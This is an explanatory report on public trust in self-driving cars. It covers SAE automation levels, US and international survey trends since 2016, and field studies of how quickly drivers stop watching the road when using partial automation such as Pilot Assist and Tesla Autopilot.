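# Public trust in self-driving cars: how acceptance of imperfect automation changes, and whether it can change abruptly

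## What is being claimed about trust in self-driving cars?

A self-driving car is a car in which a computer does some or all of the driving. A common claim is that once people see such a car keep to its lane and brake for traffic by itself, they quite suddenly become willing to put up with the mistakes it still makes. The proposed explanation is that people judge the car much more by how able it looks than by how often cars of its kind crash. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a post by Waymo, the company that began as Google's self-driving project, makes a similar claim. After Google employees tried the project's test cars on their commutes in 2012, the company concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works".

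The claim is too vague to test in that form. "Self-driving" covers both cars whose driver must watch the road at all times and cars with no driver. "Trust" can mean a belief or a habit, and "suddenly" could mean within a week or a decade.

### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, and its current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level describes the feature running at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

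Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E can operate at Level 0, 1 or 2 on SAE's scale of driving automation, depending on which features are on. It is at Level 0 when the driver steers and works the pedals, even if automatic emergency braking is on. SAE doesn't count emergency braking as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a chosen gap to the car in front, brings the Mach-E to Level 1. Lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, would also be Level 1 if it ran alone. Ford's BlueCruise runs both at once, which makes it Level 2, or partial automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, although "Full Self-Driving" suggests a higher level.

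At Level 3 the car does the driving and the human must take over on request. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a pilot fleet of Level 3 Arcfox AlphaS cars that has run since January 2026 on fixed routes, including the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway. Liability for the driving shifts to the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards, which S&P Global (2026) gives as a main reason carmakers have been slow to move to that level. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system offered in the United States, worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. Mercedes and BMW have both given up Level 3 for now, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in the German trade magazine Autohaus. Very few people have ever sat in a Level 3 car, so the public has had little chance to form an opinion of one.

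A Waymo taxi is at Level 4, which means it does all the driving within a set area and set conditions, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Waymo's remote staff do help when a car gets stuck. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 instances of such help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four per hundred rides. A Level 5 car could do all the driving on any road in all conditions, but none exists.

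| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and system share them | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System, within its set area and conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, everywhere |

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, avoids the word "self-driving" for the higher levels of automation because people too often use it for cars that still need a driver. "Driverless" is a safer term if it refers to Level 4.

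### From operating the car to supervising it

Level 2 differs from Level 1 in only one column of the table, but the driver's job changes. With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver still has to steer, which takes constant small corrections and so requires looking at the road. Lane centring takes over that last continuous task. The driver must now watch for whatever the system misses, such as a stopped lorry or worn lane markings, and step in before it matters. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the educational group PAVE, reprints SAE's wording that drivers "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. Some Level 2 systems also require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

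Officially, driver assistance has not changed the driver's responsibility. NHTSA summarizes the human's role at Levels 0, 1 and 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". The phrase becomes "System Drives, You Ride" only at Level 4. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the NTSB, the US government's crash investigators, likewise describes the Level 2 driver's role as staying alert and ready to take control at any time.

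It is hard to tell whether a driver is supervising the system, because an attentive driver and a daydreaming one get the same smooth ride until the system makes a mistake. The SAE levels don't show this either, because they describe the role that the designers intended. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. Finding out what people actually do at Level 2 requires observing them.

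### How many such cars there are in late 2026

Partial automation is now common in new cars. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted by Xinhua. The American figures are older. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, found Level 2 on none of the 2016 models and on 33.8% of the 2023 models built by the end of July 2023. Today's share is probably a good deal higher, because the trend was still upward and the partnership's nine carmakers, which account for about four-fifths of the US market, do not include Tesla.

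*Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), a report for a US road-safety research centre, describes Level 2 as "ubiquitous on new vehicles", but the figures in its abstract are for automatic emergency braking, which is not Level 2. Carmakers add to the confusion by advertising their more capable supervised systems as "Level 2+", a label that SAE's rules do not permit, as the blog Safe Autonomy points out. According to a market estimate in Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates*, up to eight million cars sold worldwide in 2025 had such systems, all of which leave the driver legally responsible.

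New cars are also a small share of traffic. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.5 years old, and the National Safety Council cites an estimate that only 19% of registered vehicles will have adaptive cruise control with lane centring by 2027. Most people surveyed about driver assistance in 2026 therefore probably don't own a car that can do what the claim describes.

Driverless cars are rarer still, and nearly all of them are taxis. In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) described them as generally confined to particular services in select cities. The number of cities is rising quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put Waymo's total at 14 in September, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The openings were gradual at first, but by mid-October anyone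 in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard. At the start of December, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a driverless service had just started on the Las Vegas Strip and that taxi fleets were growing on three continents.

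### Trust, reliance, acceptance and tolerance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do its task when its failure could harm them. A driver approaching a line of stopped cars at 65 mph trusts their car if they believe it will brake. If the system cannot detect stopped cars at that speed, the driver has overtrust, which is more trust than the system's ability warrants.

Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as switching it on, keeping a foot off the brake or looking down at a phone. It doesn't always match trust. A driver may tell a pollster that these systems can't be trusted and still read messages while the car steers. Another may trust the system completely but leave it off because they enjoy driving. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a camera in the cabin or a log from the car.

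Acceptance is a willingness to use a system or to let other people use it. Tolerance is narrower, a willingness to go on using or permitting a system that is known to make mistakes. A resident who is pleased when driverless taxis come to town accepts them. If one of the taxis then blocks a junction for ten minutes, and the resident grumbles but still wants the service to stay, that is tolerance. Tolerance does not require much trust. A cyclist might expect the taxis to do something foolish now and then and give them plenty of room, but still oppose a ban because human drivers seem worse. The claim about imperfect cars is about tolerance, although it is usually worded in terms of trust.

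Explaining the claim requires two more terms, perceived competence and measured safety. Perceived competence is how able the system seems to someone watching or using it. A passenger can form an impression on a single trip from how the car holds its lane through a bend and how gently it stops at a red light. Measured safety is the rate of crashes or injuries per mile, compared with human drivers on similar roads, which a passenger cannot observe during a ride. Waymo's California cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor, or one per roughly 167,000 miles. Someone who took two Waymo rides of average length (4.25 miles) every day would need about 54 years to travel that far. Even then, the figure would mean little without a fair human rate for comparison, which is hard to establish because people seldom report minor damage such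 as a scraped bumper.

Perceived competence and measured safety can change independently. A software update might make braking smoother without changing the crash rate, or prevent a rare kind of crash without passengers noticing any change. Only cases like these can test whether trust depends more on how competent a car seems than on its safety record. When a car becomes smoother and safer at the same time, either change could explain a rise in trust.

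### Three readings of the claim, and what "abrupt" would mean

The claim can mean (a) that a person in the car quickly comes to rely on it, (b) that the public warms to driver assistance, or (c) that the public comes to tolerate driverless cars. People easily confuse these, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Waymo's 2015 remark, for example, was about volunteers from one company sitting in the cars, so it supports (a) at most. The meanings also differ in who bears the risk, since a driver chooses to switch on lane centring but a pedestrian at a crossing has not chosen the approaching driverless taxi.

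An abrupt change in reliance is a step in one person's behaviour within minutes or days. For example, a driver might look away from the road 5% of the time on Monday, a third of the time on Thursday, and about a third of the time from then on. The same rise spread evenly over a year would be a drift, which would count against the claim.

For the two readings about the public, the evidence has to come from a survey that puts the same question to comparable samples again and again, and the step has to be larger than sampling error, the chance variation that comes from asking some people and not everyone. The usual test for two surveys of n₁ and n₂ people, in which shares p₁ and p₂ give a certain answer, treats the difference as real if it exceeds

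1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With 1,000 people in each survey, this comes to 4.4 percentage points for shares near one half and about 3.1 points for shares near 15%. A move from 48% to 51% in a year could easily be noise, but a move to 60% would be hard to explain that way. Passing the test once is still weak evidence in a long series. Eleven yearly surveys give ten year-to-year comparisons, and even if opinion never changed, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them passed. A convincing step would also have to be large compared with the usual yearly changes and last into the next survey.

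The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as the sample size. A question about whether people would ride in a driverless taxi measures acceptance, and one about whether they feel safe near it is closer to trust. Neither measures tolerance unless respondents have the car's mistakes in mind. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) has run the Traffic Safety Culture Index, a nationally representative American survey, every year for more than a decade. The survey is useful here because it reports preference, perceived safety, trust and comfort separately in its results on automation.

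Ride counts are a poor substitute for a survey because they cover only people who chose to ride. They also rise when a company adds cars or expands into a new district, regardless of what everyone else thinks.

A smooth trend in a survey does not rule out sudden changes in individuals, either. If one person in twenty abruptly came to trust self-driving cars each year, at scattered times, the share of people who trust them would rise steadily by five points a year.

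## How has public opinion of self-driving cars changed since 2016?

Most American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2016, and most still were in 2025. The share who were afraid changed considerably in between, sometimes within months. Three of these changes were sharp and too large to be chance, and fear rose in two of them.

### The AAA surveys

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. Its main figure is the share who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

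| Survey | Afraid to ride | Change in points | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 75% | – | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | about +3 | No |
| December 2017 | 63% | −15 | Yes, but the wording may have changed |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | +10 | Yes |
| 2019 | 71% | −2 | No |
| 2022 | 55% | −16 | Not comparable, because AAA changed its method |
| January 2023 | 68% | +13 | Yes |
| 2024 | 66% | −2 | No |
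| January 2025 | 61% | −5 | No |

The 2016 figure is approximate because Automotive Fleet reported it only as "three out of four drivers." Fortune (2017) reported 78% for the next survey and described the result as unchanged.

The last column depends on how precise the surveys are. If AAA had drawn simple random samples of 1,000 drivers in both 2024 and 2025, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.15 points. A change would then have to exceed 1.96 × 2.15, or 4.2 points, to pass the usual test for two surveys, and the 5-point fall from 66% to 61% would just pass. But AAA's samples are less precise. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that the 2025 survey covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.3. The gap probably comes mostly from weighting, in which the pollster counts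 some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. Weighting also makes the result noisier. A simple random sample of only about 500 people would have the same 4.4-point margin, and with 500 in each survey the threshold rises to 6.0 points. The fall in 2025 is therefore within the range of chance. AAA seems to have read it the same way, since the summary of its results on the radio station site KQAK describes the fears as "similar to last year".

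If the earlier samples were about as precise, six points is a reasonable threshold for telling a real change from chance in every row of the table. Fear rose by 10 points in 2018 and 13 points in 2023, both well above that threshold. It then fell by 7 points over the two years from 2023 to 2025, slightly more than chance would explain, although neither year's fall exceeds the threshold on its own. So fear has probably eased since 2023, but gradually.

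### One sudden gain, soon lost

The best candidate for a sudden rise in acceptance is 2017, when the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars fell by 15 points in less than a year. In January 2018, this looked like the start of a trend. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers than a year earlier would trust a self-driving vehicle to drive them, an increase led by Millennials.

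Two-thirds of the improvement disappeared in about four months. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported that 73% were afraid by spring, after several widely reported crashes, including a death involving an Uber test car in March. Millennials, who had warmed to the idea most readily, also had the largest increase in fear of any generation, from 49% to 64%. The margin of error is wider for a subgroup than for the whole sample, but not wide enough to explain a 15-point increase.

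A change in wording may also explain part of the 15-point gain in trust in 2017. Reports of the early 2017 survey describe drivers as "afraid" to ride, while reports of the December survey describe them as "too afraid". Someone who is nervous but would still ride fits the first description but not the second. If the questionnaire changed in the same way, some of the gain came from the new wording. The later rise in fear can't be explained this way, because AAA used "too afraid" for both the December and spring surveys. This loss of trust is the best-documented abrupt change in the series.

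AAA changed its survey method between 2019 and 2022, so the biggest drop in the table, from 71% to 55%, is not a measured change in opinion. In a footnote to *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, which covers the 2023 survey, AAA warns that its data are not comparable with the years before 2021. AAA's Oregon and Idaho club dates the change to 2020 instead. A chart that joins all the points with one line would show the largest move towards acceptance where the method changed.

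### Less fear, but not more trust

AAA asks people whether they are afraid of self-driving cars, would trust them or are unsure. Between spring 2018 and January 2025, the share who were afraid fell from 73% to 61%, and the share who would trust the car fell from 20% to 13%. The share who were unsure rose from 7% to 26%.

The survey method also changed between these surveys, and the new method may simply have made "unsure" an easier answer to give. The comparison therefore can't prove that trust fell, but it does mean that the lower fear figure isn't evidence that trust rose.

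Survey results have become slightly more favorable since the change of method. Fear peaked at 68% in 2023. Auto Dealer Today's *Consumers Still Wary of Driverless Tech* (2024) reports trust at 9% in the 2024 survey, and trust rose to 13% in 2025. Given the precision of these samples, a change between 9% and 13% must exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. The 4-point rise is therefore borderline, and rounding alone could put it on either side of that threshold.

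### Expectations rose without willingness

The polling company Gallup asked Americans about driverless cars in 2018 and repeated the questions on 1–16 October 2025. James compares the two polls in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

| Gallup's question | 2018 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years | 19% | 31% |
| Would own or lease one if they became widely available | 19% | 19% |
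| Would prefer a car they drive themselves | 75% | 73% |
| Think roads would be safest with only driverless cars | 18% | 13% |
| Think roads would be safest with mostly driverless cars | 10% | 6% |
| Think roads would be safest with mostly human-driven cars | 18% | 22% |
| Think roads would be safest with only human-driven cars | 29% | 36% |

Many more people now expect driverless cars to be common soon. Nearly two-thirds of the public expect this within ten years, including 34% who expect it in six to ten years. Yet the share who would own or lease one did not change, and opinion of their safety got worse. The share who thought roads would be safer with only or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in 2025, while the share who favored driverless cars on safety fell from 28% to 19%. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the changes in expectation and in perceived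 safety are both larger than chance would produce.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that people accept the technology once they see that it works. Over those seven years, driverless taxis went from experiments to a paid service in several cities, and people noticed enough to change their forecasts, but not their own plans to use the technology. Doubts also vary by income, gender, age and education. Among people with lower incomes, 48% think roads would be safest with human drivers only, compared with 22% of those with higher incomes. The same view is more common among women (42%) than men (29%), among people over 65 (42%) than those under 30 (28%), and among people without a degree (41%) than graduates (26%).

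But answers about ownership poorly predict what people will buy. In 2000, nearly a quarter of US adults told Gallup that they would never get a cell phone, according to Route Fifty's *Most Americans Uncomfortable With Self-Driving Cars, Survey Finds* (2018). Many of them must have bought one within a few years. The flat 19% shows that willingness hasn't risen yet, but it is weak evidence about whether it will.

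Two polls seven years apart also can't show whether a change was sudden. The market research company J.D. Power measures opinion more often, using an index from 0 to 100 that combines seven questions about comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one. The index fell from 42 in 2021 to 37 in 2023, according to *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023). It rose to 39 in 2024 and was still there in April 2026, when the company surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). The share of consumers who correctly identified full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. Fewer than one in four said they were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

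The most encouraging recent figures come from YouGov, which polls volunteers from an online panel and weights them to resemble the population. Between an earlier round of questions and *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US citizens, the share worried about driverless cars fell from 76% to 69%, the share who would feel unsafe as a passenger fell from 68% to 61%, and the share opposed to driverless taxis in their own town fell from 56% to 51%. The first two declines are a little larger than sampling error, and the third is about as large as chance could produce.

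By contrast, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined over those years. The American surveys differ on whether acceptance has recently risen or fallen, but none shows a sudden rise that lasted.

### How the question changes the answer

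In a May 2026 poll, YouGov asked the same people several differently worded questions within a few days, so the answers differ because of the questions rather than because of who answered or when.

| Subject of the question | Unfavourable | Favourable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the use of driverless cars | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Feeling safe as a passenger | 61% | 29% | 11% |
| Wanting to ride in one, or having done so | 55% | 36% | 10% |
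| Allowing driverless taxis in one's own town | 51% | 31% | 18% |

The unfavourable share is 18 points higher in the top row than in the bottom one, a bigger difference than any change in AAA's series. A journalist who compared one year's "worried" with another year's "opposed" would report a large shift even if public opinion had not changed.

People can worry about a technology and still favour its use. In the YouGov poll, 61% said they would feel unsafe as passengers in a self-driving car, but only 55% ruled out a ride, so at least 6% felt unsafe without ruling one out. This group is the closest the poll comes to measuring tolerance in the strict sense, although YouGov didn't ask about it directly.

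People who think driverless cars have become safer may still consider human drivers safer. In the same poll, 38% thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, while 22% thought they had become less safe. But only 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, and 65% thought the human-driven car was safer.

Surveys get the most negative results when they make people choose between a driverless car and a human driver. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances, and 79% had little or no trust in them. Offered a taxi with a human driver at the same price and convenience, 85% chose the human. That 85% is a poor measure of how many would refuse to ride in a driverless taxi, because it includes people with only a slight preference for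 a human driver, who would happily take the driverless taxi if it came first or cost less.

Acceptance also depends on the purpose of the trip. The Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019) reported that 53% of drivers in AAA's 2019 survey were comfortable with self-driving people-movers at airports or theme parks, 44% with vehicles delivering food or packages, and 19% with vehicles carrying their own children or family. JD Power found a similar pattern in 2026, with 54% expressing high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food and 31% to transport children. Its respondents were also fairly relaxed about self-driving lorries carrying their goods, the highest-scoring item in the index, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with such lorries.

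Survey answers probably depend so much on wording because few respondents have any experience with self-driving cars. Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), who surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries, assume that people understand a new object by relating it to things they already know. Someone who hears "driverless taxi" may think of a lift, a computer that crashes or a bad cab driver, and a small change in the question can change which of these comes to mind.

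Pollsters disagree on how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup's figure was 10% in October 2025, while Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) gives half that for February 2026, and YouGov found 4% in May. The share of people who have ever ridden in one can't halve in four months. Some respondents may be counting a trip in a Tesla whose driver was supervising, or in an airport shuttle. Because polls can differ this much on a question of fact, it is risky to infer a trend by combining different pollsters' figures.

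### Britain, China and the rest of the world

In November 2026, YouGov found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities it compared, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars (*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*). Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons fear job losses most. Better driving doesn't ease that fear and might make it worse, since cars that drive well are a greater threat to taxi drivers. In YouGov's May poll, 59% of Americans named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions.

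YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* finds that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Their discomfort is therefore partly about today's cars. Most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. London's Docklands Light Railway has run that way since 1987, so many of them have already used such a train. Driving a train on its own track is also much simpler than driving a car in traffic, and the survey can't show whether Londoners are more comfortable with the trains for this reason or because they are familiar with them.

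China has long been at the trusting end of the range. *These are the countries that trust self-driving cars the most* (Buchholz, 2020) describes a six-country Deloitte survey in which Chinese respondents trusted autonomous vehicles the most. Trust in the vehicles' safety had risen across the countries over the previous three years, though people in the United States and Europe were slower to accept them. In another older survey, YouGov found that 51% of people in China were looking forward to being able to buy an autonomous car, compared with 19% in the United States, 18% in Germany and 17% in Britain. India and Mexico scored higher still, but YouGov's samples there were urban, so they probably left out many of the people least interested in such a car. China already led Deloitte's six countries in trust in 2020, when driverless taxis were still rare everywhere, so seeing the cars perform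 can't explain much of its lead.

The broadest comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in different countries ask the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses its results from roughly 42,000 respondents in 29 countries, not including Britain or China. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be "being transported in a driverless car", and the report counts answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. On average, 57% were uncomfortable. The share was highest in the Philippines and above average in the United States, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most.

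The 57% is not comparable with the 73% of Britons, because the scale has a middle band, from 4 to 6, for people who are undecided. Fieldwork dates also ranged from late 2022 to early 2026 across countries, so differences between countries may partly reflect when people were surveyed.

Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to the three uses of AI they studied: self-driving cars, robotic surgery and the replacement of jobs. The rest is variation among people living in the same country. Even in a country with an average of 57% or 73%, therefore, many people disagree with each other about whether they would ride in a self-driving car.

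## How quickly do drivers come to rely on a car that steers and brakes for itself?

Some drivers start using their phones or eating breakfast behind the wheel soon after they get a car that steers and brakes for itself. Others take two or three weeks, and some hardly change. The evidence comes mainly from cameras inside the cars, and the best-known example is Google's trial with its own staff.

### Google's trial of 2012

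In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project let employees from outside the team use its automated Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commutes. Each volunteer drove to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched the system on. According to Waymo, the company told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100% of the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras were filming them.

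Over the next few weeks, all of them said the commute had become less tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. A man who loved driving his sports car had scoffed at the idea, but he enjoyed handing over the tedious part of the trip. The company also saw that people weren't watching the road as they had promised. While the car was doing 65 mph, one man turned round and searched the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone from it.

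Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, gave more examples in a speech in Frankfurt in 2019. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* lists texting, putting on make-up and falling asleep. The company stopped the trial because of the sleeping driver. Krafcik said the system drove so well that people became "too comfortable, too quickly".

Chris Urmson, who led the project at the time, has said that drivers came to trust the car within about five minutes. That figure is best read as an impression rather than a measurement, because neither Waymo's post nor *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (Urmson, 2016), his statement to a US Senate committee, gives a time. According to the testimony, the company then gave up on cars that share the driving with a human in 2013, and in 2014 it announced a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

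Google never published the trial as a study, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. The company's accounts leave out how many volunteers stopped paying attention and how soon they did so. They also don't compare the trial with ordinary driving, during which people also text and put on make-up. The volunteers worked for the company that built the system and may have trusted it more than most people would. Google also had a reason to remember the most alarming incidents, since they justified an expensive change of plan. Arkansas Online reported in 2017 that two former Google engineers had described employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of a window and kissing while the car drove, but that a Waymo spokesman contested their account.

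Still, the trial does show that a clear instruction, a signed promise and a camera did not keep every volunteer's eyes on the road.

### At once, or over weeks?

Better evidence comes from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Between 2016 and 2019 they lent Volvo S90 saloons to drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Most of the drivers had never used even adaptive cruise control.

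In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed video of 29 of these drivers on highways. Trained coders noted when a driver was busy with something that took their eyes and a hand away from driving, such as a phone, a sandwich or the car's central screen. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on such tasks.

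| Group | No assistance, weeks 1–2 | No assistance, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, before the updates) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers, after one update) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers, after both updates) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than with it off, as if they were watching it. In the next two weeks, their distraction with the system on more than tripled. Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start and remained at about that level.

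Group C comes closest to the abrupt change that the claim describes. But a two-week average can't show whether its drivers relaxed in five minutes or five days, or whether individual drivers in groups A and B changed gradually or suddenly.

Several things might explain why group C relaxed sooner. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their high highway mileage, and the software was different. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about what the system was for and where it would fail, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it first. The study can't separate these causes, but if the training mattered, a 90-minute introduction may have relaxed drivers as much as two weeks of experience.

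The figures for groups A and B also rest on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A used it for one hour, and its overall increase in distraction could be due to chance. Both groups used the system less as the month went on. If the wary drivers stopped using it, average distraction would rise even if nobody had become more careless. Group C's figures are the most reliable of the three because they rest on 26 hours of use. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

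Reports of this research often quote a ratio of 17, but sources differ on what it compares. IIHS says in a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that the first ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, the ratio instead compares driving with Pilot Assist to driving without it in the second fortnight. The share of Pilot Assist time that group A spent with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, a real but less startling change.

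Automating the steering seems to affect drivers' attention more than automating the speed. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found that the first ten drivers were no more distracted with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving without assistance, even late in the month. That makes sense if steering keeps a driver's eyes on the road.

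A second IIHS and MIT study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 drivers week by week. None had used partial automation before, and each was lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked for attention by detecting whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver ignored those, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

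| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers triggered more reminders each week but let fewer of them escalate. They had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how to silence the reminders. In the first week, 80% of the reminders came when the driver had a hand on the wheel, but by the fourth week only 43% did. The reminder rate rose over three weeks and then levelled off, so as a group these drivers changed quickly but not abruptly.

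Averages for so few people can hide large differences between them. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The reminder rate is also only a rough measure of attention, because about half of the reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

### Evidence that drivers stay attentive

The largest of these field studies, however, found no link between using the automation and doing things other than driving, though drivers did plenty of such things (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*). The researchers lent cars from several makers to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with automated steering and speed control both on.

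This result deserves a good deal of weight. The three Volvo groups together drove only about 2,000 miles with Pilot Assist on, estimated from their hours of use and average speed. The results may differ because early systems needed help so often that nobody could relax. When a researcher in the Volvo study tried the car after its first update, the steering stayed on through curves, tunnels and exits where it used to cut out. If this explanation is right, drivers should let go sooner as the systems improve, as Krafcik argued. But the studies also differ in their cars, drivers and ways of coding distraction, so comparing them can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

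People also differ in how fast they relax. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Advanced Driving Simulator Measures Driver Interactions with Automated Driving System* (2017) describes an experiment at the University of Iowa in which participants took three simulated drives. Some were very comfortable from the start, some became comfortable fairly quickly and others took a long time. The simulated car was at Level 3, and the researchers gave participants a trivia quiz to do while it drove, so they were supposed to relax. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fast people start to break the rules for using automation, only how fast they become comfortable with it.

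Owners of newer systems mostly remember coming to trust them slowly. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2024, 15 of whom used it for at least 90% of their driving. Many said they became familiar with it gradually, over repeated trips. One said they had to rebuild their trust after every software update because the car might behave differently. Another never fully trusted the system because it would take a familiar junction the same way 98 times out of 100 and then do something else.

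Even so, one of the 17 users had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and not remember driving. These accounts suggest that attention can lapse suddenly even when stated trust grows slowly. However, they are memories from a small group of keen users, and people may not notice when they stop paying attention.

### How long a driver needs to take back control

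IIHS (2024) found little evidence that Level 2 automation prevents crashes, so it may not make up for the inattention of drivers who use it. The driver must still take over when the automation fails, and a driver who is reading a message needs time to return to the task. Engineers call this the handoff or takeover problem.

Waymo's 2015 post cites two studies of how long drivers take to regain control. In one, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely. In the other, conducted for NHTSA, some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control, though a typical driver was faster. The NHTSA study, *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), tested prototype cars on closed tracks. One of its co-authors worked for Google's self-driving project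 and another for General Motors.

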